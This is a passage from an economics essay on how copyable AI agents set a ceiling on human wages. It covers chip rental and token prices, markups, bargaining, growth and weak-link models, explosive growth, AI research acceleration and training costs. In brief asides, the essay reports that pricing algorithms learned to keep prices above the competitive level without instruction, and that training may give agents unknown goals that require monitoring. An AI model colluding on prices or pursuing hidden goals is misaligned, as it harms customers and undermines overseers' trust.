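| $3.53 (advertised) | $0.18 | $1.77 | $3.53 | $7.06 |

Newer chips cost more to rent. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports two index prices for Nvidia's B200 in early December, $6.62 and $8.92 an hour, which are 2.4 to 3.3 times the October price of an H100. Firms presumably pay more because a B200 does correspondingly more work in an hour. If so, the ceiling is about the same on either chip.

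The bigger uncertainty is k, which Zhu assumes rather than measures. Token prices offer a separate estimate. In October, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 writes 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do an eight-hour day of software work. If these models wrote as many, those tokens would cost $8 to $80, or $1 to $10 an hour. Agents also read far more than they write. Reading ten tokens for each one written would triple the cost, to between $3 and $30 an hour, although sellers usually charge less for text the model has recently processed.

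Comparing an agent's cost with a person's also requires counting failed attempts and checking. Suppose a task would take a programmer four hours at $60 an hour, or $240. An agent's attempt uses $12 of tokens and succeeds 70% of the time, and a programmer spends half an hour checking each attempt, which adds $30. If the firm repeats failed attempts until one passes, each completed task costs an average of $42 ÷ 0.7, or $60. That is a quarter of the programmer's cost, but free tokens would lower it only to $43, because the firm would still pay for checking.

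Checking also raises the wage ceiling in this example. Tokens cost $3 for each hour of the programmer's time they replace, but the firm would pay up to $15 an hour for someone to do the task by hand, because that avoids the failures and checks. If pay for checking fell along with pay for programming, the ceiling would drop to about $5. So while agents still need human supervision, a calculation based only on chip rental can understate the ceiling several times over.

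### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

During 2026, chips became more expensive to rent while tokens became much cheaper, as Phillips (2026) describes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. The two prices can move in opposite directions because the cost of a token is the chip's rent divided by the number of tokens the chip produces. If a chip rents for $4 an hour and produces 2 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $2. If better software then quadruples the chip's output while the rent rises to $6, a million tokens cost 75 cents. In Restrepo's model, better algorithms also raise the rent on chips and lower the cost of tokens.

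Phillips instead emphasizes competition from cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which have forced sellers to cut prices, and concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge by a growing amount. Competition and the previous cause could both be at work, but we can't infer a growing loss from the two price trends alone without knowing how many tokens each chip now produces.

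Spending per task can rise even as token prices fall. A programmer might pay 5 cents for a chatbot's 5,000-token answer about a bug, at $10 per million tokens. A year later, the same answer costs 1 cent, but the programmer asks an agent to find and fix the bug, which takes 2 million tokens and costs $4. The price of the same capability has fallen by 80%, while spending per task has risen 80-fold. Users may also pay for more attempts, longer reasoning or faster replies. Moonshot, for example, charges twice as much for a version of its Kimi model that runs two to three times as fast.

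The wage ceiling for a job is the cost of the cheapest agent that does it as well as the person. A firm's decision to spend more for a better result than the person could deliver does not raise that ceiling.

If the price halves, total spending rises only if usage more than doubles. Phillips reports that usage surged in 2026 but growth in spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense-management company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most because a fairly cheap model can now do much of their work. Zhu points out that cheaper cognitive work might also increase demand enough to employ more people on tasks that agents can do, though each person would earn no more than the ceiling.

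### How quickly supply responds

Improving the software is the fastest way to run more copies, because it can be updated on every chip already installed. Adding hardware is much slower. A data center usually takes one to three years to build, and a chip plant or a large connection to the power grid can take longer. When demand surges, the price of renting chips therefore rises before the number of chips does.

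Rental contracts suggest how long buyers and sellers expect the shortage to last. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that customers who committed for three to six months paid about $40 million a year for each megawatt of AI computing. Recent three-year contracts cost more than $20 million a year per megawatt, and five-year contracts cost between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Building a megawatt cost $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years. A customer who needs chips now therefore pays roughly four times the yearly building cost, while one who commits for five years pays at most about twice that cost.

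Some of this difference compensates owners for the risk of having to find a new renter for aging chips. The rest probably reflects an expectation that supply will catch up. If r fell from the short-term price to the five-year price, Zhu's ceiling would fall by half to three quarters, even if the agents did not improve.

High rents give owners a strong reason to expand. At recent B200 rents, a cloud provider recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The same report warns that chips may start to arrive faster than data centers can install them. 吳's *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy 451 Research that the world needs more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-center capacity by the end of 2030 to run the servers the firm expects manufacturers to ship. Chips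 cannot run copies until they are installed, so power and buildings may limit the supply of agents even if chip production keeps up.

There were also signs of oversupply in November 2026. The Information described a sudden surplus of unsold servers, and its article *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who suspected that some startups had rented too much. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX cut its rent for chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and that Anthropic returned some chips. New US restrictions on serving Chinese customers freed more capacity. The head of one cloud company estimated the freed capacity at about a gigawatt and thought that was too little to cause a glut.

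The price data so far support that view. SpaceX's reduced rent was still higher than either B200 index, and Сизов reports that the indexes had risen by 20% and 40% in three months. Some firms can have spare capacity while there is a shortage elsewhere, particularly if they rented more than they needed when they feared running out.

### If compute outran worthwhile problems

A lasting surplus of compute would have a much larger effect on wages. Garicano's *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), an analysis for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, extends the model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* to this case. In the model, people and AI try to solve problems, and those who fail can ask someone more knowledgeable for help. AI is autonomous if it can work on a problem without human involvement. The result depends on whether there is more compute than problems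 worth using it on.

In a numerical version of the model, a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 70% of the problems it attempts, so each attempt is worth $70 on average. With free entry and competition, the supplier of the problem and the supplier of the compute divide that $70. A less knowledgeable person solves 35% of problems alone and passes the rest to an AI helper, which needs a fifth as much time to help as to work on a problem of its own. Together they also solve 70%. The person earns what remains of the $70 after paying for the problem and the help.

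| Situation | Price of a problem | Rent for the compute to attempt one | Person's pay per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| More problems than compute | $0 | $70 | $60.90 |
| More compute than problems | $70 | $0 | $0 |
| Anyone can create a problem for $20 | $20 | $50 | $43.50 |
| Anyone can create a problem for $60 | $60 | $10 | $8.70 |

While compute is scarce, a human worker is valuable because they save compute. Once some compute is idle, its rent falls to zero, as in Song's model. Whoever controls the problems, such as a company with customers to serve, can then use AI to solve them for free and keep all the gains. Everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and only people who can solve problems the AI cannot still find work.

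Garicano then lets entrepreneurs create new problems, which means turning a messy need into a task that AI can attempt. They have to specify the job, supply data, check the result and make it safe to pay for. If this costs less than the $70 that an attempt is worth, entrepreneurs keep creating problems until compute is scarce again. The rent on compute then settles at $70 minus the cost of creating a problem, and human pay is positive. Better access to data, clearer liability rules and cheaper verification would all lower that cost. In the earlier programming example, human checking accounted for most of the cost of using an agent, so the cost of creating problems may matter more than the price of tokens.

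When compute is plentiful but AI is not autonomous, every problem needs a person at some point, so neither compute nor problems earn any rent and all income goes to labor. Garicano gives the example of radiology, where AI beat radiologists on some benchmarks in 2017, but radiologists' pay has since reached record highs. He argues that each case still involves a person because real cases vary and because of liability.

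The rescue through new problems assumes that they all cost the same to create. If entrepreneurs start with the easiest ones and later ones cost more, the rent on compute falls as compute grows, and reaches zero when creating another problem costs $70. Human pay can also stay above zero but be too low to live on, as the last row suggests. Restrepo's model has no such glut of compute because additional compute can always do more of every kind of work. In practice, investors would stop buying chips well before the rent reached zero, because they need to recover what the chips cost. The rent could therefore reach zero only if investors had already bought chips expecting more demand, and it would stay there only until demand recovered or the chips wore out. Operators would still have to pay for electricity while the rent was zero.

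### What sellers can charge above cost

If a model's owner is the only one who can offer it, the rent on chips is only part of an agent's price. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much per token as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison reports that Opus scored 58 on a widely used index of capability, compared with Kimi's 55. The price difference shows that customers will pay extra for a somewhat better model, but it doesn't measure Anthropic's markup, because Opus may also cost more to run.

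Competition from rival models limits how far above running cost a seller can price its model. For example, suppose a correct contract review is worth $100 to a law firm and an incorrect one is worth nothing. The best closed model gets 90% of reviews right, a downloadable model gets 80% right, and each costs $5 per review to run. The firm gains $75 per review on average from the downloadable model, so the closed model's seller can charge at most $15, or $10 above cost. On a simpler task that both models get right 99% of the time, the seller can charge only the $5 running cost.

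The markup thus depends on how far ahead the closed model is at the particular task. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many users still pay for the most intelligent model, but costs fall dramatically once an openly licensed one can do the job. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that open models will gain share mainly in repetitive automation.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the current lead of closed models by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of today's best downloadable one. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with downloadable weights, was 177 days behind. On its own index, Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged four months since January.

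Those figures may understate how long a seller can charge a markup. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. A customer's own work is more like a private test, because developers could not prepare their models for it. Even a ten-month lead, however, gives a seller little time to recover the cost of training. If developers expect too little profit from new models, they may invest less in them or stop giving away the weights.

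Publishing the weights lets any company with enough chips sell the same model. When Willison wrote about Kimi's price, Moonshot was still the only seller, and it charged the same as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol. The weights came out on November 4. Competition among hosts can push the price down toward the cost of compute, but not below it for long.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) mentions two ways markups might survive competition. First, agents of one type may work better with others of the same type, so a customer would want the model its suppliers and clients already use. Second, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, both in laboratory experiments and in retail gasoline markets.

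A markup raises the ceiling on human wages, because firms compare a worker with the full price of an agent. If the seller charges twice the cost of the compute, Zhu's ceiling rises from $2.74 to $5.48. Zhu notes that antitrust action against chip makers, or a public supplier selling compute at cost, would lower the ceiling. Such policies would benefit customers at the expense of people who compete with agents.

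### Pay that depends on a worker's own interests

Economists also explain wages by what workers want and what they can refuse. A copy that belongs to a company receives no pay, so these theories can explain its price only through what its owners or sellers want and can refuse. The theories could apply directly to an emulation that was able to turn down work and keep its earnings.

A person's reservation wage is the lowest pay they will accept for a job. It depends on their savings, their other options and how much they dislike the work. A copy has no minimum of its own, so the minimum comes from what its operator could earn by using the chip for something else. An operator who can earn $8 an hour by running an engineering agent on a chip won't use that chip for bookkeeping at $5. When agents lower the pay for a task, people's reservation wages determine who leaves it. A government payment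 to every adult would raise reservation wages but not the ceiling.

Efficiency wages are pay above the market rate that an employer offers to get better work, such as by deterring shirking. If an employee could save $5 worth of effort a day by shirking, with a 10% chance that the employer would notice and dismiss them, the threat of dismissal works only if losing the job would cost them at least $50. The job therefore has to be worth at least $50 more to them than their next-best option. A copy keeps none of the money and need not fear dismissal. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, whereas designers can in principle give an agent goals that leave it no reason to shirk, which would make monitoring unnecessary. They also warn that developers can't be sure what goals training has produced. A firm may therefore still have to monitor its agents, but paying their owner more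 would not make the agents more diligent.

The seller does face a similar incentive. Customers can't easily tell whether it has switched them to a smaller model that costs less to run, but a seller that earns a good markup has more to lose if they find out and leave. Among human workers, efficiency wages may shrink because AI makes monitoring cheaper. If the chance of detecting the shirking employee rose from 10% to 50%, the threat of losing $10 would be enough to deter shirking.

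Bargaining matters when both sides would lose by parting. If an employee produces $50 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, they and the employer have $30 to divide, and an equal split gives a wage of $35. If an agent could do the same work for $26, the firm would pay the employee no more than that. The employee would still accept no less than $20, so they have only $6 to divide, and an equal split gives a wage of $23. The employee loses $12 an hour even though the firm never runs the agent. A strike is also less of a threat if copies can fill in. The sellers of copies, rather than the copies themselves, negotiate with large customers, who can threaten to use a rival or downloadable model.

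People might use agents to bargain for them. Hadfield and Koh recall an old result in game theory, that you can get a better deal by sending a negotiator who is less eager to reach one than you are. This is easier with AI than with a human representative because designers can choose an agent's preferences. But if an employee and an employer have $30 to divide, and each sends an agent that will accept no less than $18, the agents can't agree and both sides get nothing.

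Employers can pay people less than their marginal product if leaving is difficult. A hospital that is the only large employer of nurses in a town must raise pay to attract another nurse, and usually has to give its current nurses the same raise. If 1% more pay attracts 4% more nurses, the most profitable wage is four fifths of a nurse's marginal product, or $40 for a nurse who produces $50 an hour. A firm has little of this power over copies. It can usually rent another copy without paying more for the rest, and the owner of the chips can quickly move them to a different customer.

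Employer power can therefore keep human wages below Zhu's ceiling, which assumes competition. If an agent can do some of the nurses' work for $10 an hour, the hospital compares that with the full cost of hiring another nurse, including the raises it would have to give the other nurses. If nurses' responsiveness to pay is the same, the hospital would offer them $8 an hour.

The seller of an agent may gain similar power over its customers. A company that has built its software and records around one seller's agents cannot leave easily, so the seller can charge it more than a new customer would pay. Downloadable weights protect such a company only if it can move its work to another model at a reasonable cost.

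## Whether uncopied tasks hold back growth

Markups and bargaining affect who receives the income from copies, but the size of that income depends on growth. In growth models, the Kaldor facts of steady growth and a constant labor share hold because savings can buy machines but not workers.

### Growth from reinvestment alone

Suppose a workforce never grows or becomes more skilled, but savers keep buying machines for it. In the earlier example, where output is proportional to √(workers × machines), four times as many machines only double output. Savings double as well, but four times as many machines wear out each year. Eventually all savings go into replacements, and growth stops.

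Growth continues only if people become more productive. Machines and output then grow at the same rate as productivity, and the labor share stays constant.

If machines can do everything people do, output is instead

Y = AK + BL,

where K is the value of all machines, L is the number of people, A is the yearly output of a dollar's worth of machines, and B is the yearly output of a person. Suppose 100 people produce $50,000 each, and $12.5 million worth of machines produce 40 cents a year per dollar. Savers invest a quarter of all output and, for simplicity, the machines never wear out.

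| Year | Output of machines | Output of people | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | $5 million | 50% |
| 10 | $21 million | $5 million | 19% |
| 20 | $62 million | $5 million | 7% |
| 50 | $1,169 million | $5 million | 0.4% |

Each year's savings buy enough machines to raise output by 10%, and this growth can continue forever without new technology. The labor share, BL/(AK + BL), approaches zero although people produce as much as before. If A also rose by 2% a year, growth would speed up from about 11% to about 29% after fifty years. Neither Kaldor fact would then hold. But growth lasts only if the savings from what machines produce are more than enough to replace the machines that wear out. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, replacing them would take a quarter of what machines produce. Savers invest only that quarter, so growth would fade.

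Fast growth does not always lower the labor share. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without people, but making consumer goods still requires both people and machines. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is exactly one, people keep a constant share of income. For example, if the stock of machines grows by 30% a year and a third of consumer spending pays for the use of machines, consumption and wages both grow by about 10% a year.

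Trammell and Korinek compare this to the recent past, when manufacturing has used more and more machinery while services have kept employing many people. They set the case aside because it depends on an elasticity of exactly one. If the elasticity is higher, the labor share falls toward zero. If it is lower, consumption can't keep growing faster than people's own productivity, however many machines there are.

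### What Baumol's cost disease limits

The economist William Baumol explained why services such as haircuts and concerts become more expensive as factories improve. Suppose 100 workers can each make ten shirts or give ten haircuts a day, and customers always want equal numbers of both. Together they produce 500 shirts and 500 haircuts a day. If shirtmakers become ten times as productive, a haircut costs as much as ten shirts, and haircuts take 91% of spending instead of half. Economists call this rise in the relative cost of whatever is hard to improve Baumol's cost disease.

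If machines then make unlimited shirts for free, all 100 people cut hair. They give 1,000 haircuts a day, and customers want 1,000 shirts to go with them. Consumption has only doubled, and more shirts would add nothing.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2019 model that Trammell and Korinek review. The economy needs both the automated tasks and the tasks people still do. Each newly automated task lets people concentrate on the remaining ones, which has the same effect as making them more productive. With an elasticity of substitution of one half between tasks, automating 1% of the remaining tasks every year raises people's effective labor by about 2% a year. The labor share can stay constant because the tasks people still do become more valuable as their number falls. The Kaldor facts are therefore compatible with centuries of automation, provided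 that people always have essential tasks left to do.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculate how much output could rise if some tasks stayed with people forever. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks and 100 people, with ten people on each task. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, output is the harmonic mean of the ten quantities, which is ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals. At first, output is 10. If AI then does nine of the tasks in unlimited quantities and all 100 people move to the tenth, the nine reciprocals fall to zero and output rises to 10 ÷ (1/100), or 1,000. That is a hundredfold increase, but further copies can't raise output beyond it. If only the original ten people had the skill for the last task, output would rise only tenfold.

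In general, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where f is the fraction of tasks left to people, ρ = 1 − 1/σ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Tasks left to people | Elasticity 2/3 | Elasticity 1/2 | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 64 times | 16 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 1,000 times | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |
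| 1% | 1 million times | 10,000 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |

Most of these limits are very high. A hundredfold increase in output would mean growth of 26% a year over 20 years, or almost 10% a year over 50. However, the formula assumes unlimited AI work on every automated task. If AI and people together could supply only ten times as much work on each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

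### How slowly weak links might give way

The table also shows that the largest gains come from automating the last tasks. With an elasticity of one half, automating half the tasks raises output fourfold, while reducing the unautomated share from 10% to 1% raises it a hundredfold. For this reason, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to speed up only after AI can do the vast majority of essential tasks. Until then, the remaining tasks limit output, as when a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

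Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links and try to measure how much they have mattered. They find that since 1950, machines in US private business have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would not have happened, even with the same improvement in machines. The estimate relies on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

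Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, including the effect of automation on research. If AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The infinite figure means that nothing in the model limits growth any longer, and is not a literal forecast.

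*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, but much also depends on timing. The blog Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts earlier automation than Jones does, and therefore growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on past data, from a period when no machine could take over new tasks as flexibly as people do. Their results are therefore a better guide to how weak links slow growth than to when AI will remove them.

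Dividing work into tasks can be misleading. Trammell told Epoch AI about an example from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI, who had to explain something to him by email and then on a call. A language model could have written the email faster, but she would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so writing it herself took less time overall. A model would save her time only if it could also handle the call, and then it would save all of it. If many jobs are like this, the gains from automation will arrive later and more suddenly than task counts suggest.

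People might also invent new tasks as fast as AI takes over old ones, as they have in the past. Trammell and Korinek doubt this can go on indefinitely, because people draw on a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and a machine that has all of them could do the new tasks too.

### Ideas and the number of researchers

Research needs separate treatment because everyone can use an idea at once. A method that raises output by 1% does so in ten factories or ten thousand, so the total number of researchers affects how fast everyone's income grows. But later ideas tend to be harder to find. Growth theorists often assume that technology improves at a rate proportional to

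Z^(−β) × R^λ,

where Z is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. With a fixed number of researchers, Z grows more and more slowly. For steady growth, R must keep rising, and technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of R. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that λ/β is about one third for the US economy. On that estimate, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to improve technology by 1% a year, which a human population can't sustain forever.

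Copying AI workers removes the need to raise and educate more researchers. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Such brain-based counts are unreliable, but the growth rate matters more than the starting number. The capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months. At that rate, the number of virtual researchers would grow 64-fold in five years. With λ/β at one third, 64 times as much research effort would eventually make technology about four times as productive.

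Such a burst could fade if people were still essential in production. A 1% improvement in technology would then raise output by about 1%, which would pay for about 1% more chips for research. But the next 1% improvement would take 3% more research. Long-run growth would therefore still depend on growth in the human population. If the population grew 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

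The feedback may be stronger in the industries where AI researchers do most of their work. The efficiency of computer chips has risen about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve it. If other industries contributed nothing to that rise, λ/β for chips would be about 5. The ratio also appears to be above one for AI software. Copying strengthens the feedback too, because every virtual researcher can be as good as the best. Average ability probably fell as more people became researchers, and one study that corrects for this raises the estimate of λ/β for the whole economy from one third to three fifths.

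Other models of innovation are less favorable. If a company can profit from an invention only until someone makes a better one, faster research shortens that period and discourages investment. Aghion and colleagues constructed a case in which partly automating research slows growth. Trammell sees some of this effect in the market for language models, where customers soon leave for a competitor's better model, but he thinks a shortage of researchers explains more about growth in general.

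### Whether growth would explode

Once AI can do all the work in both production and research, better technology raises output, which pays for more copies, and some of those copies improve technology again. In Restrepo's model, where wages level off but output does not, technology grows at g_Q/β and output at

g_Q × (1 + 1/β),

where g_Q is the growth rate of compute. Restrepo assumes that research effort has constant returns (λ = 1), so a λ/β of one third implies a β of 3. If compute grows by 30% a year, output then grows by 40%. Using compute only for production would give 30%, and using it only for research would give 10%. Both uses together do better because each improvement in technology makes all the compute in production more valuable.

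Restrepo doesn't expect this to become an explosion, because output would grow ever faster only if compute did, and Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to the rest of the economy. If investors instead spent a steady share of income on chips, so that compute grew as fast as output, g_Q would have to equal four thirds of itself. No positive growth rate can do that, so growth would accelerate until something else limited it. Restrepo and the economists who predict an explosion therefore disagree mainly about whether a richer economy could expand its compute correspondingly faster.

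Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak in a year. In their model, growth accelerates if the return to research is as estimated above and doubling everything investors can build raises output by more than about 60%. Growth in the model can therefore accelerate even if scarce land and other fixed inputs keep output well short of doubling.

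By one calculation, growth could exceed 30% a year without any improvement in technology. To grow that fast, the economy would need to save about 20% of its output if the computing equipment for one AI worker cost $15,000 and the AI did the work of an average American. It would need to save all of its output if the equipment cost $150,000. The calculation relies on an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, which could be ten times too low, and leaves out the cost of robots.

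Erdil and Besiroglu then consider what might prevent explosive growth.

| Possible obstacle | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Countries gain too much by allowing AI |
| Scarce land, energy or capital | Unlikely | Energy use and built-up land could expand about a hundredfold |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | The last tasks bring the largest gains |
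| AI that people can't trust to work alone | Unlikely | It would have to leave a large share of tasks to people |
| Research that is harder than expected | Very unlikely | Cheap AI workers could drive growth without it |
| Statistics that miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors in measuring output have been small |

Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI regulation to England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers evaded the bans, which the government had abandoned by the 1840s. The comparison is imperfect because a law requiring a human doctor to approve every treatment is much easier to enforce than a ban on moving blueprints abroad.

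Even if each obstacle to explosive growth is unlikely, it could be fairly likely that at least one occurs. But the obstacles are not independent. Slow automation and untrustworthy AI both matter much more if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. With a quarter of tasks left to people and an elasticity of substitution of one third, output could rise at most eightfold. Over 20 years, that would mean growth of 11% a year, which is extraordinary but not explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against confidence in that figure because they reached it by applying growth models to conditions far outside the data behind them.

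### What AI researchers could do in late 2026

AI research may be the first kind of research that copies take over, since most of it happens on computers. The nonprofit METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The longest horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since added tasks that would take people far longer, and report that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

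Much of this progress has been in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Research often can't be checked this way. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

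Models do better when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. The best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled every three months. Growth in their final scores has not sped up in the same way, and the scores still double only about every 15 months. A model can therefore save a lot of computing without finding much better solutions.

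These results suggest that copies can already do much of the work of running AI experiments, and sometimes replace the judgment needed to design them, but that people are still better at deciding what to study. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, choosing problems is a weak link. If people have to do it, a million copies may mostly run more experiments on problems a few people chose.

### When experiments run short

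Even perfect AI researchers would need computing power for experiments. If research progress is the harmonic mean of research labor and experimental compute, the elasticity of substitution between them is again one half.

| Research labor | Compute for experiments | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| Unlimited | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

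With a fixed amount of compute, unlimited researchers only double the speed of progress. The fifth row shows what might happen if they also chose experiments as efficiently as Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal, so that each unit of compute did the work of 2.3 units. Better judgment can raise this limit in a way that more labor of the same quality can't. Copies also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so adding researchers leaves less compute for their experiments.

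Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes empirical evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

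Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Growth in compute had not accelerated, so if compute alone set the pace of progress, extra labor should have made little difference. Davidson still thinks that a shortage of compute could slow research later, and the table supports this caution. If AI explains somewhat more than half of a doubling, it has made progress about 1.5 times as fast. Tripling research labor would have that effect even in an economy where progress could never exceed twice its original speed, so an early speed-up is weak evidence of how high the ceiling is.

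Some discoveries may also require larger training runs. Davidson mentions algorithms that work only at large scale, which researchers could not find by running many small experiments. When one experiment depends on the result of another, adding researchers can't shorten the wait. Trammell compares this to an assembly line, which engineers can improve only so much in five minutes, however many of them there are. But a larger AI system might raise that limit by coordinating a project better than many separate people can.

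Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast if AI fully automates its own research, even if progress doesn't accelerate further. The effect on the wider economy would depend largely on whether AI learned to do the tasks that still limit output, including physical ones. Trammell and Korinek expect automated research to help AI learn these tasks sooner, so a temporary burst of research could have a lasting effect on growth. They found little sign of a growth explosion in economic data up to 2025. Machines and people were still complements, and growth was not rising. But an explosion that began in AI research would barely show up in those data at first, because AI research is a small part of the economy.

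## Who gains from training when skills can be copied

Developers have to pay to train better models, and until AI can do every essential task, people also have to learn the skills it lacks. Economists explain who pays for training by asking who will collect the return. Gary Becker gave the standard answer for human workers.

### Why trainees pay for general skills

In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) called training general if it makes a worker more productive at many firms, and specific if it raises productivity mainly at the firm that provides it. Suppose a $20,000 course raises an accountant's output by $5,000 a year at any firm. Other employers will then offer $5,000 more, and the current employer must match them or lose the accountant. Either way, an employer that paid for the course would get nothing back. The accountant therefore pays, usually by accepting a lower wage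 during training.

Suppose instead that the course covers the firm's own bookkeeping system and is useless elsewhere. If the firm pays for everything and keeps the whole return, the accountant loses nothing by quitting, but the firm loses its $20,000. If the accountant pays for everything, a layoff would make the training worthless to them. Becker concluded that the firm and the accountant will share the cost and the return in the same proportion. For example, the firm might pay $12,000 and keep $3,000 of the yearly gain, while the accountant pays $8,000 and gets a $2,000 raise, which gives both a reason to continue the employment.

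The US armed forces ignored this logic and lost trained people to civilian employers. They paid for general training, then paid skilled people less than those employers did. Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the military.

Both results depend on the skill staying with the person. Becker contrasted training with research on this point. Nobody can use a person's skill without that person's permission, whereas competitors can freely use an invention that is neither patented nor secret.

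### Training costs spread over many copies

An agent can't quit or take its skills to a competitor, so whoever controls the weights can pay for its training and collect the whole return. Becker's distinction between general and specific training therefore no longer determines who pays. Becker also counted the output lost during training as a major cost. That loss is smaller for agents because existing copies can keep working while the developer trains their successor.

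The owner can also spread the training cost over every copy. Suppose training a model costs $10 million, running a copy costs $2 an hour, and each copy works 2,000 hours before a better model replaces it.

| Copies | Training cost per hour worked | Running cost per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $2 | $5,002 |
| 100 | $50 | $2 | $52 |
| 10,000 | $0.50 | $2 | $2.50 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.005 | $2 | $2.005 |

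Copying makes very deep training worthwhile. A person works about 80,000 hours in a 40-year career, so a skill that adds $1 an hour to their output is worth at most $80,000. The same skill in 10,000 copies of a model is worth $20 million over the model's life.

The saving depends on having enough work for the copies to do. If customers need only 1,000 hours of some rare skill before the next model arrives, a $10 million training run for that skill alone costs $10,000 per hour of work. People may keep such work longer, unless training for more common tasks also teaches the rare skill.

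Imitation replaces staff turnover as the main threat to the investment, since competitors can't hire the agent away. They can train their own models on its answers, steal its weights or wait for a downloadable model that does as well. If the owner can charge more than the running cost for only three months, roughly the lead that Raschka measured, 10,000 copies work 5 million hours in that time. The owner then has to recover $2 of the training cost from each hour instead of 50 cents, and must charge $4 an hour. In this respect, training an agent is more like Becker's unprotected invention than like training a person.

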